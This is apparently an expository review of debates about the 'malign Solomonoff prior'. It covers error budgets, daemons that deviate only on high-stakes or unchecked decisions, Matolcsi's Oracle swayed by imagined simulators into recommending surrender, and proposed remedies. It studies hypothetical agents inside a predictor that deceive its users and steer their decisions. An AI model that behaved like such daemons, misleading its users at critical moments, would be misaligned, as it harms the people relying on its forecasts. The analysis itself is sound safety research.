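In the example, D/H is 1,024, so the total loss from all future errors is just over 10 bits. The daemons can cause all of this loss with one confident error. If there are many of them and they take turns, they can instead cause about ten errors in which the user thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

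The cost of an error also depends on how sure the user has to be before acting:

| Confidence the user requires | Cost of one error | Errors within 500 bits | Errors within 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 500 | 10 |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 150 | 3 |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 75 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 bits | 50 | 1 |

A more cautious user could refuse to act whenever any hypothesis with more than a billionth of the weight disagrees with the rest. The intended model could then block the daemon's prediction as long as it is no more than 30 bits behind. Kosoy has discussed such thresholds and argues that a system that pauses at every tiny conflict will always be pausing. In the worst case she is right, because a pause that removes only a billionth of the weight uses up about 1.4 billionths of a bit, so a 10-bit budget allows some seven billion pauses. A looser threshold would cause fewer pauses,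 but Kosoy expects daemons to be so far ahead that the intended model could no longer block their predictions.

### Errors that matter and errors nobody sees

Log-loss does not weight forecasts by their stakes. A town below a dam might need a daily forecast of whether the dam will hold, which comes to about 11,000 forecasts over 30 years. A daemon that is right every day except the day the dam breaks might lose 10 bits in total. An engineer who gives the true outcome a probability of 90 per cent every day, including that one, loses about 1,670 bits. The daemon scores far better, but the town would have been much safer with the engineer.

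A reviewer of Xu's essay nevertheless argued that enough data must solve the problem. No computable method predicts better than the universal prior in the long run, so agents who deviate from the truth eventually lose all their influence. So the user only has to feed in enough data before asking for any predictions that matter.

This is correct in the limit. Every program that eventually goes wrong does so at some finite point, so D/H shrinks towards zero. But a billion accurate predictions don't count against a daemon that hasn't yet deviated, and the reviewer conceded that nobody can know how much data is enough.

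One commenter replied to the review that the agents could limit their deviations to important decisions where the user never learns the right answer, since an unchecked error doesn't affect the daemon's weight. The commenter agreed that a malign prior wouldn't matter much if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. The reviewer accepted the point about feedback but put less emphasis on catastrophes. In the reviewer's view, the user has to be able to recognise the right answer in every class of decisions that the agents can identify, and can then include examples of each class in the data beforehand.

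Predictions about actions the user doesn't take are the clearest case of missing feedback. Suppose that every day the user chooses between an action worth 1 and a better one worth 2, and that a daemon with 99.9 per cent of the weight predicts that the better one will lead to disaster. The user always takes the first action, and every forecast about it comes true. The daemon loses no weight, so the limit of 50 errors doesn't apply, and the user gives up a unit of value every day. Trying the better action once would eliminate the daemon, but a user who believes the forecast has no reason to try it. Leike and Hutter found this weakness in AIXI.

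In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth noted that threats may for this reason stay credible longer than promises. A user who does what the simulators want and gets no reward learns that the promise was false. Another participant answered that the user may learn this too late, since the simulators could ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power, before any reward is due.

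### How long the fear of intervention lasts

We can estimate how quickly the fear of intervention should fade if, as Wyeth argues, important moments become rarer. He treats simulations that differ only in when the simulators intervene as one hypothesis, with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention. A moment with an n-bit description gets roughly 2^(−n) of that hypothesis's weight.

If the hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the intended model's weight, an intervention at a moment that takes 10 bits to describe has as much weight as the intended model. An intervention at a 20-bit moment has a thousandth as much, and one at a 30-bit moment has a millionth. Fewer than 2^21 moments, about two million, can be described in 20 bits or less. Even if they all fell within the first 2^30 seconds, or 34 years, they would make up only 0.2 per cent of that time. Over 2^40 seconds, about 35,000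 years, they would make up less than one second in 500,000.

The total weight on later interventions declines much more slowly. One simple code gives all the numbers with k binary digits a combined weight proportional to 1/k². Under this code, about 2 per cent of the original weight is left after 34 years without an intervention, and the simulation hypothesis still leads the intended model by 20 to 1. After 2^60 seconds, or 37 billion years, it leads by 10 to 1. The intended model doesn't catch up until about 2^620 seconds have passed. If the shortest possible descriptions are used instead of this code, the remaining weight eventually falls more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero.

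A large remaining weight isn't always dangerous, because most of it is on interventions far in the future. Under the same code, the chance of an intervention in any given ordinary second after 34 years is less than one in a billion. The risk is higher at moments with short descriptions.

Even if simulators keep launching fresh copies of the user's world, as Wei Dai proposed, the weight of each new batch must eventually shrink, though perhaps very slowly. Copies that intervene at different times print different data, so they are separate hypotheses, and their weights can't add up to more than 1.

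A decision can also have a short description without falling on a round date. In a 2022 post that LessWrong lists among the variations on Christiano's argument, Charlie Steiner considered someone who finds a device that computes the universal prior. If this is the only time anyone in that universe uses such a device, the manipulators need to specify little beyond the universe itself, because they can just look for the person using the prior. If everyone like this person has used the device, picking out one of them takes as many bits for the manipulators as for the true physical hypothesis, and the answer is probably safe. But the first person to use it for a crucial decision is in danger again, because "the first" is a short description.

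Steiner had expected the prior to be fairly harmless, because there are too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do it from. Rough estimates changed his mind. He guessed that our universe takes a few hundred bits to describe and a simple computer a few thousand, while finding one particular observer among all the branches of a quantum universe could take 100 million bits or more. A manipulator who can avoid most of those 100 million bits has an enormous advantage. He was about 85 per cent confident in the conclusion, but it depends on the estimate for locating an observer, which is the hardest to check.

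### Whether the user is making a mistake

If simulations really do hold most of the weight, perhaps the user ought to believe in them. Wyeth originally took this position. He thought the universal prior gave the right probabilities, so if it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should take that possibility just as seriously. On this view, the high probability is unwelcome but accurate, not the result of an attack.

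In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) defends part of this view with a story. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. Aliens make unjust demands for territory, and by any normal calculation humanity would win a war against them. People ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

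The Oracle, however, reasons that moments like this are rare in reality but take little computation to simulate, and that each real case could have millions of simulations. Many would contain only the Oracle and its observations. Whoever runs these simulations probably wants to influence real Oracles, and the Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among such simulators than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an angry President if it recommends war and a satisfied one if it recommends giving in. It tells the humans that giving in is more likely to win approval.

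Matolcsi blames the people who asked the Oracle for a probability when they needed an expected value. He doesn't think the Oracle made an elementary mistake, because most beings in its position are in simulations. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 such Oracles are simulated, and that the decision matters a million times as much in reality as in a simulation. The one real case then has a weight of 1,000,000 and the simulated cases have a combined weight of 999, so humanity should go to war even though giving in has a 99.9 per cent chance of leading to approval. The two sides would balance if there were a million simulations for each real case. Matolcsi expects real decisions to matter more in total, because a real civilisation may come to control much of its universe. He allows for exceptions, such as simulators who give rewards in a huge universe of their own.

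He also thinks the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. In a simulation that contains only the Oracle, the people asking for advice don't exist. A farmer who loses his home under the treaty has good reason to think that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle's probability may therefore be wrong for him even if it is right for the Oracle.

One commenter replied that an Oracle is defective if it predicts well in simulations but terribly wherever humans are real. This is compatible with most of what Matolcsi says, since an accurate estimate of where most Oracles are doesn't help the people relying on a real one.

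Matolcsi uses the universal prior only for the case where reality is infinite. There are then infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so comparing them requires weights. The universal prior assigns these based on how many bits it takes to describe a universe and a moment within it. He finds it natural to weight universes this way but calls it "wacky" to do the same for moments. With these weights, the simulators no longer need to run millions of copies, because one copy at an easily described place can have a large weight. The Oracle's belief is therefore only as reasonable as the rule for weighting moments, and Matolcsi doesn't claim to know the right rule.

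### The missing assumption of being computed

Wyeth changed his mind because he came to think that the universal prior leaves out the fact, known to every real user, that they are part of the universe they make predictions about and their reasoning runs on a brain or a machine. Without this assumption, daemons that aim only at decision-makers get credit for explaining where the data come from.

In the earlier calculation, which used made-up figures, the intended model took 200 bits and the daemon took 185, of which 150 picked out the user's camera among the important places. If the prior starts from the assumption that the data come from one of the important places, the intended model also needs only 150 bits to pick out the camera. The daemon still needs 185, so it goes from 15 bits ahead to 35 bits behind.

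If simulators ran a trillion copies of the user's surroundings, and each copy added its full weight as Dai supposes, they would gain 40 bits and be 5 bits ahead again. Wyeth doesn't accept that copies add up this way. Adding the assumption therefore removes the advantage that Christiano identified, but doesn't settle whether running many copies makes a simulation more likely.

Wyeth compares the argument to an argument for God. Someone who believes minds are separate from matter might find it unlikely that they are a thinking being rather than a rock. They could explain this by a creator who also thinks and takes a personal interest in them, then try to work out what the creator wants. Wyeth used to be sure Solomonoff induction would reject such reasoning because of the added complexity. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people should, because it initially assigns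 such a low probability to being inside a robot.

The same omission weakens the loss bound, which holds only for computable sources. A world that contains someone using the exact universal prior isn't computable if its future depends on their predictions. The reviewer of Xu's essay gave an extreme case in which someone has a copy of the predictor, uses it to find out what the original will predict, and arranges the opposite. The user loses at least one bit on every such prediction, and the total loss has no limit. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI, when it is part of its own world, fails in ways that critics have long suspected. They concentrate on a version that applies the universal prior to its actions as well as its observations.

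The reviewer concluded that daemons are dangerous only where Solomonoff induction already fails for other reasons. The reviewer expected that a good theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about would also remove the daemons. A commenter doubted this. Reflective oracles, for example, handle self-reference consistently, but the commenter thought a prior built on them would have the same problem with daemons.

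Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to supply the missing assumption. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and don't need a separate rule for turning that world into the reasoner's observations, so daemons can't gain by having a shorter rule. She says that daemons would remain but lose their astronomical lead. The commenter agreed that they would lose one advantage and doubted that the others would bring them within the 30 bits that a threshold of one in a billion requires. Kosoy asked what a daemon could still explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis couldn't. She suspects that a user and an AI who both reason this way would reach the same beliefs, which would answer the farmer's complaint, but she has no proof.

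A cruder remedy is to exclude simulations from the start. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, uses "metacosmology" to mean the study of which simple universes produce minds and what those minds would want. She suggests that this knowledge might allow people to build an "atheist prior", which gives no weight to simulation hypotheses, but warns that this could be very difficult in practice. No general procedure can tell from a program's code whether agents will arise in it and take over the output. Such a prior also provides no loss bound if the user lives in a simulation, which is when the bound would matter most.

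### Deciding to ignore the manipulators

Some participants in the discussion of Wyeth's post wanted to leave the prior alone and change how the user makes decisions. A user who firmly ignored possible simulators would give them no reason to run a simulation.

The objection was that the user needs forecasts to decide anything and can't recognise a daemon's forecasts as hostile. A proponent answered that the user could reason about how the world would differ if their own decision procedure were different, but admitted that nobody has a formal theory of such reasoning.

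This objection is decisive against a user who receives only a probability. A user who can inspect the separate hypotheses may be able to recognise some that depend on simulators with a motive. Even then, refusal deters only simulators who foresee it. If daemons are 1,024 times as heavy as the intended model, refusal has to deter all but one in 1,024 of them, by weight, to make the odds even. To reduce the remaining daemons to a hundredth of the intended model's weight, it has to deter all but about one in 100,000.

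Kosoy recommends committing not to accept blackmail from potential simulators, on the grounds that knowing what they want could itself be dangerous. This commitment would help against threats that the user recognises as threats, but not against a misleading forecast that a dam will hold.

Using causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its actions cause, doesn't help either. Wyeth pointed out that such an agent won't bargain with universes it doesn't believe it is in. But as another participant replied, if the agent believes that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in a simulation that rewards obedience, it should obey under causal decision theory too.

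The commenter who raised the problem of feedback also proposed a more thorough change. The user would choose actions by their expected effect on whatever the user values, and would use induction only to learn what those effects are. Daemons might still have most of the weight in forecasts of the user's experiences, but little weight in a calculation of what matters. This is close to Matolcsi's advice to act on expected values, and it answers the objection better than a refusal does because the user doesn't have to identify anyone as hostile. But the user needs values that are independent of the forecasts. The commenter warned that an AI that learned its values by applying Solomonoff induction to its observations of a human could be manipulated again.

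### Predictors that someone could run

The bound on errors carries over to practical predictors more easily than the daemons' weights do. Any predictor that keeps a weighted list of programs and conditions on the data has a bound of the same form, and its errors can also come at the worst moments. This includes the version with cut-offs on length and running time. A critic of that version doubted that such a bound could rule out programs with goals, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how it could. The commenter who had proposed the cut-offs added that programs on a real computer can do more than print predictions, which is all the theory assumes they do, and might try to trick the hardware they run on.

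Whether any daemon would be on the list is a separate question. Steiner called the malign prior "not a big deal" because nobody has a device that computes it. Without one, nobody simulates the manipulators or acts on their messages, and practical methods don't respond to programs they can't run. He also doubted that abstract reasoning could replace simulation, because beings in a simple universe may have complex desires, and working out which bits they would send usually means simulating them while they simulate us. A commenter thought people could still make reasonable guesses about what they would do. Steiner then suggested a possible exception, a bomb that destroys the universe if the predictor prints a 1. In that case, one might guess that most manipulators would prefer a 0.

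Matolcsi's Oracle doesn't have to run anyone's program either. It makes rough guesses about what exists and who is likely to be simulating it, and the simulators may live in universes much like ours. His argument therefore avoids the objection that the universal prior is uncomputable. Kosoy thinks the danger from an advanced AI depends on how much metacosmology it knows. These arguments apply to a reasoner far more capable than the predictors Steiner had in mind. Matolcsi says probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

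If such a reasoner existed, its users could take little comfort from the calculation of 50 errors. The ideal user drops a daemon after one wrong bit because the daemon's program printed that bit. But a reasoner that only guesses at what simulators want can decide after a failed prediction that it misjudged their plans, and keep believing in the simulators. Unless it reduces its confidence by the full 10 bits each time, the same belief can mislead it again at the next important decision.
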